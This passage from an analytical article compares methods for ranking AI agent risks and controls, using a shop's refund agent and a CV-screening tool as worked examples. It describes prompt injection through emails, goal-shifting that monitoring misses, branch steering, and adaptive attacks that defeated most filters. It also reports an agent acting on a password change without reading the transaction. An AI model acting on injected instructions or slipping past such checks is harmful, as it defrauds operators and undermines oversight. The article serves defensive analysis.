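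| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The sum of the ten ratings determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills. OWASP calls the result the Agentic AI Risk Score, or AARS:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection that the team has tested and can consistently enforce. A score of at least 9 is Critical, at least 7 is High, at least 4 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

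In one of OWASP's ten worked scenarios, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results, and the monitoring doesn't notice. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the assistant's factors add up to 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the calculation is

AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

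This moves the problem from Low to High. With strong mitigation the score is 7.08 × 0.67 = 4.7, or Medium. In cases like this, where most of the score comes from the agent rather than the flaw, OWASP sensibly advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or increasing human oversight, because patching the flaw alone won't help much.

### How AIVSS changes the order

The uplift shrinks as the CVSS score rises because the gap to 10 is smaller. This is easy to see in three of OWASP's scenarios, which all have a factor sum of 6.5.

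| Scenario | CVSS | Uplift (AARS) | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant gives inaccurate results | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| A development flaw leaves gaps in the logs | 5.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| A compromised software library lets an attacker take over the machine | 9.3 | 0.4 | 9.7 |

If k stands for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is

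10k + (1 − k) × CVSS.

Here k is about 0.63, so each additional CVSS point adds 0.37 points to the final score. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order as long as k is the same.

Problems in a single agent often have similar factors, so AIVSS often ranks them much as CVSS would. It can change the order more when a team compares problems across agents with very different factors. OWASP states that the uplift can significantly reshuffle the CVSS order, but in its own ten scenarios the uplift only separates one tied pair and reverses the order of one other. Both problems in the reversed pair are Critical, and their unrounded scores differ by 0.06.

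AIVSS also makes the scenarios harder to tell apart. CVSS rates three of the ten as Critical, three as High, three as Medium and one as Low, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High. OWASP tells teams to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a team with these ten problems would learn less about where to start from AIVSS than from CVSS alone.

Small judgements can also move a system into a different band. OWASP gives the assistant a full mark for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. Under the rubric, agents get a full mark if they can alter tools, control flow or code, and half a mark if they can change only their own prompts or configuration. Half a mark would therefore be defensible, and would bring the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

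Adding a human reviewer would also lower the score to 6.7, because the assistant's autonomy rating would fall from 0.5 to 0 even if the reviewer caught nothing. An agent could get that 0 with reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom approved the planted dangerous command.

Mitigation has a much larger effect. No score can exceed 10, so a strongly mitigated problem scores at most 6.7. With strong mitigation, the compromised library would fall from 9.7 to 6.5 and rank below the inaccurate assistant if the assistant had no protection. OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as provisional, based on design consensus, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. Its ten scenarios show how to calculate a score, but they don't test whether a higher score means more harm.

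### What a CVSS starting point leaves out

None of the ten factors directly measures the harm from one wrong decision. If the shop raised its refund limit from €500 to €50,000, an attacker could steal a hundred times as much per email, but the agent's ratings for autonomy, memory and the other factors could all stay the same.

The assessor can record some of the harm in the CVSS ratings for integrity and availability, but these ratings are coarse. OWASP rates integrity "high" both in a scenario where an employee poisons a public relations agent's database and in one where false data leads an agent to shut off a city's water. It rates the inaccurate assistant's effect as low because the assistant doesn't crash or leak the entire database. A low rating may be right for an assistant that recommends films, but an assessor should choose a higher one for an assistant that recommends drug doses.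 The formula doesn't require anyone to consider what the assistant is for.

CVSS has environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. In SC Magazine's article, Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys warns that these metrics depend on data from the user, and that organisations without the staff to supply it will rely on their suppliers' scores. AIVSS starts from the base score, so a team that wants to include its own circumstances has to make that adjustment deliberately.

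Ordinary errors are harder still to score. The old return policy in the index has no attacker, so an assessor can't say how complex the attack is or what account it requires. Entering 0 for CVSS doesn't solve the problem. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, the score would be

10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3.

The score would be 3.3 with the multiplier for a flaw that has no known exploit, which would change the error's rating from Medium to Low. A spelling mistake by the same agent would get the same score as a wrong payment. It makes more sense to leave ordinary errors out of AIVSS and estimate their harm directly.

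### Decision tables

Instead of calculating a score, a team can look up the priority in a table. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) works this way. The US cybersecurity agency's version, CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, has five inputs:

- whether anyone is exploiting the flaw
- its technical impact
- whether it is automatable
- how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system
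- the effect on public well-being.

The result is Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Act means the organisation's leaders need to be involved and staff should fix the flaw as soon as possible. The last two inputs reflect harm more directly than the AIVSS factors do.

"Automatable" is easy to misread in a ranking of AI systems because it describes the attack rather than the system's decision. *Gathering Information about Automatable*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it as whether an attacker can reliably automate the steps from finding a target to exploiting it. A lender's model may refuse loans without human review, but the answer is "no" if an attacker has to tailor each fraudulent application by hand. The answer can be "yes" for a script that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, even if a clerk at each company approves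 every payment.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft table for agents, does include the agent's autonomy. The team chooses one of three values for each of three inputs.

- Exploitation: none, a public method of attack, or active attacks.
- Agentic impact level: a copilot with heavy constraints and human oversight, a specialist with significant autonomy in its own domain, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy.
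- Systemic impact: contained, significant or critical.

These give 27 combinations. One leads to Defer, seven to Scheduled, eleven to Out-of-Cycle (sooner than the normal schedule) and eight to Immediate.

The refund agent is a specialist, and attackers have well-known ways to hide instructions in emails. The priority is Out-of-Cycle if the shop considers the possible loss significant, and Scheduled if it considers the loss contained. The team can see which judgement changed the priority, and it doesn't have to multiply ratings that aren't real quantities.

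In the table, harm also affects priority somewhat independently of autonomy. When there is no known attack, a copilot whose compromise could cause critical harm gets Out-of-Cycle, while a prime mover whose effects are contained gets Scheduled. Out-of-Cycle suits a hospital tool that only advises doctors on doses. Once attacks are under way, both systems get Immediate. A team with few staff might want to change the prime mover's row, since the harm there may be negligible.

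This method also handles ordinary errors poorly. Nobody is exploiting the old return policy, so the first input is "none", and with a significant impact the priority is Scheduled. A hidden-instruction attack that nobody has yet tried on the shop would get a higher priority. A team could correct this by treating an error that is already happening like an active attack.

To test earlier SSVC trees for ordinary software, analysts in CERT/CC's *evaluation of draft trees* worked through example vulnerabilities, recording the evidence for each choice and how long each case took. Such trials can show whether people can use a tree, but not whether the resulting priorities prevent the most harm. OWASP intends the decision tables to complement the AIVSS score by translating severity bands into decisions.

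### Likelihood times impact

Some newer methods keep the multiplication that Microsoft criticises. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts the six STRIDE threats to AI and rates each threat for likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Likelihood is 1 if the attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, and 5 if anybody can run it with an automated tool. Impact ranges from 1 for a negligible loss of quality to 5 for a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. The method multiplies the two ratings and classes a product of 20 or more as Critical, 12 to 19 as High, 6 to 11 as Medium, and 5 or less as Low.

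A catastrophic attack that needs rare skills therefore scores 1 × 5 = 5 and is rated Low, the same as a trivial attack that anyone can carry out (5 × 1 = 5). The Low rating for the catastrophic attack gives the false comfort that Microsoft warns about, so a team that uses the method should check every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its score.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on one chatbot in an isolated test environment. The chatbot used Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times. Two reviewers judged whether the chatbot had left its permitted scope, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content.

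The attacks succeeded in 80% of runs. The researchers then removed markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails so the model could distinguish them from its instructions. The success rate fell to 15%, so they lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2, which reduced the risk score from 20 to 10.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that these fixes help against these prompts. It doesn't test the ranking, because the researchers never compared the chatbot's risk score with the harm it caused or with other systems' scores. The percentages also seem to be approximate, since 85% of the 30 runs in a category would be 25.5 successes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the ratings rely heavily on judgement and that different analysts may score the same threat differently.

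In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate version. They analysed more than 1,200 incidents and sorted the ways that AI systems fail into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. They score each group for likelihood and impact, then apply an exponential function to give severe risks more weight. Finally, they adjust the score for context, regulation, technical exposure, where the system operates and the risk that remains after controls.

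Applying the same increasing exponential function to every product of likelihood and impact keeps the products in the same order. Only the adjustments can change that order, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights a team gives them.

The last layer of CORTEX includes a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain values at random many times and records the spread of the results. The simulation could be useful even without the rest of the method. Suppose the shop expects two to eight wrong payments a day and thinks it would take 5 to 60 days to notice. The total could be anywhere from 10 to 480 wrong payments. If the shop can say which values within those ranges are more likely, a simulation can estimate how often the total would exceed, say, 300.

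CORTEX draws on recorded failures, so it can include ordinary errors, unlike methods built purely around attacks. But it has the same gaps as those records, so the likelihood ratings have to come from somewhere else. Building categories from past incidents also doesn't test whether the scores predict future harm.

### From wrong answers to permissions

All these methods begin with threats or flaws that somebody has already thought of. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) propose beginning with the mistakes a model makes in a test. An organisation first tests the model on questions that resemble its real work. It then identifies the abilities the model would need for each wrong answer to cause harm, and removes those abilities unless the right answer also needs them.

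Their example is an assistant that handles classified documents. An analyst with clearance for secret material asks for a summary of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing. Some lines have no classification mark. The right answer is to suggest marks for a person to review and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. There are three wrong answers:

- mark every unmarked line top secret without telling the analyst
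- mark every such line unclassified, also without telling the analyst
- leave the lines unmarked but use them in the summary.

Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might have. The wrong answers depend on two that the right answer doesn't need, which are editing the notes and summarising lines that have no mark. Without those two permissions, the assistant can still do its job correctly but can no longer carry out any of the three mistakes in full. In general, the permissions to remove are

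those that the wrong answers need − those that the right answer needs.

This method includes ordinary errors from the start, because a wrong answer counts the same whether or not an attacker caused it. It also directly identifies a control. For example, the shop could test its agent on 400 old refund emails. If the agent sometimes copies an amount from the email instead of calculating it from the order record, the shop can remove the agent's ability to enter an amount.

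The subtraction doesn't help when the right and wrong answers need the same permission. For example, refunding €120 for a kettle requires the payment tool whether or not the customer returned the kettle. The shop then needs a narrower permission, such as one that allows refunds only after the warehouse has checked the parcel.

The method doesn't rank permissions either, though a team could add a ranking by multiplying how often each mistake occurs in the test by the harm it would do in use. Tests also miss situations that nobody included. Pistillo and colleagues accept these limits of benchmarks and present their method as a complement to threat modelling. They illustrate it with one invented question and report no model's answers to it, so they show that the reasoning works in one case but don't measure how many harmful mistakes the method would prevent.

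### The methods side by side

The methods give quite different amounts of attention to decisions, data sources and harm.

| Method | Decisions without a person | Data sources | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Teams check for autonomy and human approval | Any external influence is high-risk by default | Sets the priority | An argument about scale |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Help select threats | Help select threats | A separate step | Expert consensus |
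| OWASP's AIVSS | One factor in ten | Indirectly, through language, context and memory | Coarse CVSS ratings | Ten worked scenarios |
| CERT/CC's draft table | One input in three | No separate input | One input in three | A draft; analysts tried older trees |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | No separate rating | Mapped before scoring | Half of the product | One chatbot, before and after fixes |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Possible through context | Possible through technical exposure | Part of the basic score | Categories from over 1,200 incidents |
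| Pistillo and colleagues | Through permissions | No separate step | Decides which wrong answers matter | One invented question |

A direct test of a ranking would have teams score many systems, record harm over the next year or two, and check whether the top-ranked problems caused more harm than the others. The test would need to include problems the teams did not address, because a good control might prevent the harm and make a correct high score look wrong.

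Until someone runs such a test, a team can compare a method's order with its own harm estimates. By the earlier estimates, the shop's old return policy costs €400 a day and an attacker €2,500. CERT/CC's draft table puts the attack first. But if the shop notices the attack in its accounts after two days and the old policy only after 30, the attack costs €5,000 and the old policy €12,000. The shop should then correct the index first, unless it expects the attacker to return more than once in that month.

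## Which controls rise in the ranking, and do they work?

Correcting an old return policy and stopping a fraudster take different controls. The harm estimate shows what each control can contribute, because a useful one makes at least one of these terms smaller:

lasting harm = decisions per day × share wrong × days until discovery × harm per decision × share that cannot be undone.

| Group | Examples | Term it mainly reduces |
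|---|---|---|
| Limits on action | Fewer permissions, caps, delays, approvals | Harm per decision, and how many wrong decisions take effect |
| Limits on influence | Write permissions, approved sources, separation of instructions from data | Share wrong |
| Detection | Independent checks, plausibility limits, audits | Days until discovery |
| Repair | Decision logs, restored data and models, compensation | Share that cannot be undone |

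Because the terms multiply, halving any one halves the harm, and halving three leaves an eighth. A team can therefore start with whichever term is easiest to reduce. But the reductions don't multiply when two controls stop the same wrong outputs. For example, a €200 payment cap and an approval step for payments above €200 both deal with large payments, and neither affects a wrong payment of €80.

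### Limits on action

Limiting what an AI system can do helps against both attacks and ordinary errors, because it works even if nobody recognises that an output is wrong. *APEX* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, is based on the observation that hidden instructions affect things outside the system only when the agent acts.

The simplest limit is to remove permissions. OWASP's *General controls* recommends that an agent start with none and receive each one only for a particular task and a limited time. The software that runs the tools should enforce this, because an attacker may persuade a model to ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version in which the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's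 chatbot, for example, might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or to the password page. Hostile text could at worst make it pick the wrong link, but the chatbot can't handle any other request.

OWASP also offers a rule of thumb that an agent without human supervision should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. The refund agent does all three, so under this rule it needs human supervision.

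Caps reduce the harm from each decision and from a series of them. A limit on single payments isn't enough, since a fraudster can send many emails. With a cap on the total paid per hour,

worst loss = hourly cap × hours until somebody stops the agent.

If the shop caps payments at €2,000 an hour and notices a fraud after six hours, it can lose at most €12,000, however many emails arrive. But the fraudster can use up the cap on purpose to make honest customers wait. If Knight Capital's router had been limited to 100 orders for each of its 212 customer orders, it would have sent at most 21,200 orders, about 0.5% of the actual number.

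A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to cancel it. The shop can recall a refund for 14 days, so if it also holds each payment for two days before sending it, the number of wrong payments it can no longer stop is

k × (t − 16),

where k is the number of wrong payments a day and t, which must be more than 16, is the number of days until discovery. At five wrong payments a day, the hold saves all five lost payments if the shop discovers the error after 15 days. After 30 days it still loses 70 instead of 80. A delay is therefore only worth much if some check is fast enough to use it. Meanwhile, 200 customers a day wait two days longer for their money. OWASP suggests a minimum delay only for the highest-risk actions.

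Approval also takes a lot of time. At four minutes each, the shop's ten large refunds take a supervisor 40 minutes a day, and approving the other 200 payments would add more than 13 hours. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a planted dangerous command, and they did worse after many prompts, so it makes sense to save approval for a few high-harm decisions.

The design of the approval step matters too. In what OWASP calls a staged commit, the agent prepares a payment and a person releases it in the payment system, where they see the actual payment instead of the agent's summary. This works only if the agent can't alter the payment after the person has looked at it. If a system uses approval codes instead, each code should expire and be valid for only one amount and one recipient.

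Limits on action do little about small errors or failures to act. The €80 payments under the old return policy would pass every cap here, and so would the agent's wrong refusals, because they move no money. To limit wrong refusals, the shop would have to stop the agent from refusing claims by itself. At 60 refusals a day, that would take four hours of a clerk's time.

### Limits on influence

Limits on influence reduce the share of wrong outputs, mainly by keeping bad data out of the decision. Six employees can edit the shop's return policy. If each account is equally likely to introduce a bad change, cutting the number of editors to two removes two-thirds of that risk. But with fewer editors, a correction may have to wait until one of them returns from holiday, so the shop could have fewer attacks but more outdated data.

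Limiting the agent to approved sources works in a similar way. The shop could let the agent retrieve policy pages but not customer reviews. The approval should cover a source's content as well as its name, because the owner can change the content later. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes storing a hash of each tool description that a user approves and halting the agent if the description changes. Legitimate updates then need a new approval too.

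Provenance records show who wrote a piece of data, when, and where the system got it. They don't change any output by themselves, but they let software enforce rules such as "only text from the finance team may set refund terms".

The hardest problem is separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, and a language model has no barrier between them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this separation to memory protection in conventional computers, which lets a program write to an area of memory or run code from it, but not both, so an intruder can't send data and have the machine run it.

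Developers have tried to train models to separate instructions from data by marking some text as data and teaching the model not to follow instructions in it. Attackers can still trick models trained this way. The rule may also be too strict, because an agent is useful partly for acting on what it finds out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a less strict version with layers of trust, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything a tool returns. It concludes that separation, if attainable, would stop many prompt injections but probably not all of them.

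### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) puts the separation into ordinary software. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, welcomed it as an apparently important advance. It uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted data, while the quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. For the refund agent, the design would work roughly like this:

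1. The shop's instruction to handle the newest refund request goes to the privileged model, which hasn't seen the customer's email.
2. The privileged model writes a short program for the whole task.
3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It stores each result under a name, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
4. When a line requires reading, the software gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer.
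5. The software labels every value with its origin and permitted uses. A value made from several others inherits their restrictions.
6. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the shop's policy. It blocks any call that breaks the policy, or asks a person to approve it.

A simplified program might be:

```
email  = read_newest_email()
order  = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
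record = fetch_order(order)
amount = work_out_refund(record, policy)
pay(amount, record.card)
```

Suppose the email contains hidden text that tells the agent to pay €480. The privileged model has already written the program and never reads the text. The quarantined model may follow it, but the most it can do is return a false order number. The amount still comes from the order record. The order number still comes from the customer, so the shop needs the same deliberate exception as under Biba's rule.

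The fixed plan is also the main reason agents complete fewer tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return along the way. An employee could ask the agent to summarize a supplier's email, but not to follow whatever instructions are in it. They report that designs of this kind, including CaMeL, reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with and without hidden instructions.

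### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the planning model more freedom. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. A result made from two pieces of data is trusted only if both pieces are, as under Biba's rule, and only people who may read both may read the result.

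FIDES hides a tool's result from the planning model only if seeing it would lower the trust level of what the model has read so far. The planning model can open a hidden result, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Against a simpler defence, which removes unneeded tools at the start of a task, 20 succeeded. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary agent. The checks were therefore enough to stop the attacks in this test, and the benefit of FIDES was that the agent could complete more tasks with the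 checks on. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On a simple average across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with checks 42% and FIDES 50%. Some failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so it would probably fail fewer tasks with today's models.

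Other failures occur because the design works as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The file is untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment even if the file is a genuine bill. A better model will not complete these tasks unless somebody changes the policy or vouches for the file.

The result of zero successful attacks also depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target, and one field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through.

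### Attacks outside the guarantees

These designs control which actions an agent takes but don't guarantee that the content is right. If an employee asks for her calendar to be sent to her boss, hostile text in the calendar can change the message but not the recipient. In FIDES, an email can similarly cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary. Costa and colleagues didn't count such changes to text as successful attacks, which is reasonable in a test of the agent's actions. A ranking by harm has to count them, since a false summary of a patient's record could do more damage than an unauthorised message.

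When a plan contains branches, an attacker can also influence which one the agent takes, which is called branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need branches because nobody knows in advance what will appear. A malicious advertisement that contains no instructions can still get the agent to click it by looking like a cookie notice. A defence has to keep untrusted data from choosing the branch or setting important details such as a recipient. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* proposes checking each request against a list of the pages and fields that belong to the approved branch.

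Some decisions are meant to depend on data that an attacker may control. The shop's plan might say to pay if the customer's photograph shows a broken kettle. A customer who sends a fake photograph then gets the money, even if every label is correct. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no, which Costa and colleagues consider unlikely to carry an injection into the plan. But if the question is whether a claim is genuine, a wrong yes could still lead to a €500 payment.

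CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user, the planning model and the tools. This suits an agent that treats customers' emails as data. If the shop let customers chat with the agent, they would become its users and could type instructions directly. The guarantees also don't cover poisoned tool descriptions or ordinary errors. In one FIDES test, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o changed it because one amount was high, without reading the transaction's description. The action broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

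*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 41 defences and found that all of them protect integrity, 17 also protect confidentiality, and none protects availability. An attacker could still trap an agent in an endless loop, so a cap on the number of steps is worth adding.

### Filters and adaptive attacks

Filters are easier to install than a new architecture. A filter is usually a second model that reads the input or output and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Other common defences are adding warnings to the model's instructions and training the model on known attacks.

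In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 such defences. Some were designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, repeatedly adjusting them to each defence. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

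These rates don't predict a company's losses. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their automated attack on filters had access to the filter's confidence. Someone who emails the shop learns only whether he gets paid. The human attackers are more worrying because they succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information and feedback.

None of the 12 defences was an architecture like CaMeL or FIDES, so the study doesn't show whether those designs would have withstood its attacks. FIDES was tested against a fixed attack, the kind of test Nasr and colleagues criticise. The better argument for these designs is that rewording an email doesn't change its label. A filter has to detect every hostile email, whereas a label check only has to identify the email as coming from a customer. This argument fails if the labels are wrong, the policy is too permissive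 or the software has a bug, and an adaptive attacker would look for those weaknesses.

Later work has generally kept to this distinction. Kolluri and colleagues cite the study as a reason to exclude defences without guarantees from their comparison. *CapLite* (2026), which describes a design for agents that run on small models, tested the effect of the design's enforcing component by removing it. The agents then completed 5.6 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Although that is only 1.4%, at least one attack succeeded on each of the eight models.

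Filters still have a place. They are cheap, and Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. But suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts and a fraudster tries independent variations. After 22 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%.

An attacker who finds an attack that gets past a filter can then reuse it. A team can reasonably count a filter as reducing how often attacks succeed, but it shouldn't use the filter to justify a higher refund limit. A payment cap still applies even if an attack gets past the filter on the twenty-second attempt.

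### Detection

Detection shortens the time until an error is discovered, and it works best when the check uses data that the original error can't affect. A second model that reads the same outdated policy will approve the same wrong refunds. A program that compares every payment with the order record would catch a refund for goods nobody bought, but it would miss refunds based on an outdated return period unless it had its own copy of the current rule. OWASP suggests that a checking model should at least come from a different model family, though Nasr and colleagues found that one attack can fool both a model and its filter.

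Plausibility limits catch outputs that can't be right or are very unusual, such as a refund larger than the price the customer paid. A limit on daily totals is less precise. If the shop makes about 200 payments a day and customers' requests arrive at random, the daily number typically varies by about 14, the square root of 200. An alarm set at the average plus three times that variation would go off above 242 payments. It would catch a surge in fraudulent claims on the first day but miss five extra payments a day, which are within the normal variation.

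An audit of random samples can find errors that look ordinary. Suppose a share p of outputs is wrong and somebody checks n of them, chosen independently and at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If 1% of outputs are wrong, n must be at least 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299. For small error rates, 3/p is a good approximation. At four minutes per check, the work grows quickly:

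| Share wrong | Outputs to check | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,000 |

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If she recognises only half, the visible error rate is 0.5% and she needs 598 outputs. The sample also has to cover the whole period and all kinds of cases. Checking 299 refunds from one Monday morning would provide little evidence about weekend refunds.

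Random sampling is likely to miss rare, targeted errors. Suppose a fraudster obtains five refunds of €480 in a month when the agent makes 6,000 payments. A random sample of 299 payments has only about a 22% chance of including any of the five. A planted trigger is even harder to find by sampling, because it causes no errors until somebody uses it.

The shop can improve its chances by sampling euros instead of payments. If the month's payments total €480,000, a checker can choose 299 of those euros at random and examine the payment each belongs to. A €480 refund is then six times as likely to come up as an €80 one. The five fraudulent refunds make up 0.5% of the money, so the chance of finding at least one is

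1 − 0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 78%.

This takes no more work than the ordinary sample. But it is worse at finding small errors, and it never selects refusals because they have no euro amount. The shop would have to sample those separately.

### Repair

Repair reduces the share of harm that is permanent. The first step is to stop the system. OWASP says operators should be able to do this immediately, with a switch the agent can't control. The team then has to find the wrong outputs, and a decision log makes this much easier. The log should record each decision's input, the documents the model used, the versions of the model and its instructions, the action taken and the person affected.

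Suppose the shop discovers after 30 days that its agent has been using the old return policy. Without a log, a clerk would have to spend 400 hours reviewing all 6,000 payments. With a log, a program can select the payments that used the old policy and involved returns between day 15 and day 30. If it selects only the 150 wrong payments, the clerk can review them in ten hours.

However, a log contains personal data, and OWASP also recommends deleting data once nobody needs it. The harm estimate helps determine how long to keep the log. If a wrong refusal typically takes 120 days to come to light and the shop deletes its log entries after 90, the records of many wrong refusals will be gone before anyone discovers the error.

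Restoring earlier data or an earlier model stops the error from continuing, but a full restore also removes every good change made since. If the log identifies one bad document, deleting it and rebuilding that part of the index is usually better. The team also has to look for copies of the error. An agent may have saved a conclusion from the document in its memory, or the shop may have trained a fraud model on past decisions. If so, the 360 wrongly refused claims would have trained that model to flag honest customers as fraudsters, and correcting the index wouldn't fix the model.

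The people affected still need a remedy. In the earlier estimate, wrong refusals left €7,200 of lasting harm because the shop couldn't reach a quarter of the customers. If better contact records let it reach 95% of them, that harm would fall to €1,440. Paying people what they were owed may not be enough for those who suffered losses like those of the Michigan claimants who lost their homes, so a remedy can't replace the other controls for harm of that kind.

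### What the controls cost

The most visible drawbacks of these controls are delay, lost usefulness and demands on reviewers' time. Architectures also need more computing, since each question to a quarantined model is another model call. The loss of usefulness can be severe on small models, where agents protected by *CapLite* completed only 25.6% of ordinary tasks.

How much usefulness an agent loses under a secure architecture depends on what it is compared with. Kolluri and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, a secure agent failed a task whenever it needed approval, while the unprotected agent could act freely. In practice, a careful company would make a person approve the unprotected agent's important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each design needed for the tasks it completed on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

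| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent, with approval only when labels break the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, their own design, adds two things to FIDES. It gives the planning model the policy, so that the model can look for a way to do the task within the policy. It also lets the agent ask a person to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval replaces ten separate ones. This saves time, but a person who overlooks a hostile line in the email authorises everything that follows from it.

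The approval counts assume that a person would stop every harmful action. Reviewers miss some, so this assumption favors the ordinary agent. The counts also cover only approvals needed for security. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can't replace human review as protection against a model's own mistakes. An agent that misreads a genuine order record and pays €900 instead of €90 has used only trusted data, so the label check lets the payment through. The shop should therefore keep its supervisor's approval for refunds above €500 even if it adopts one of these designs.

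## What does the ranking look like for one system?

Candidate screening suits a worked example because the system decides many cases, reads documents that strangers write and learns from its own results. NIST (2026) uses it as one of two examples in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI. In that example, a model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The employer updates the model after interviews and hires. NIST gives no figures, so the employer's numbers below are invented, as are the details of its tool.

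Suppose a large employer receives 40 applications every working day. Its screening tool scores them, passes the best eight to a recruiter and emails rejections to the other 32 applicants that evening. No employee reads the rejected applications. Every three months the employer retrains the model on the results of interviews and hires. All days in this example are working days, and a year has 260.

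### What the tool decides

| Decision | Who can overrule it | If nobody acts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an application | Nobody, because staff don't read rejections | The rejection stands | 32 a day |
| Pass an application to a recruiter | The recruiter, who reads the CV before any interview | The applicant waits | 8 a day |
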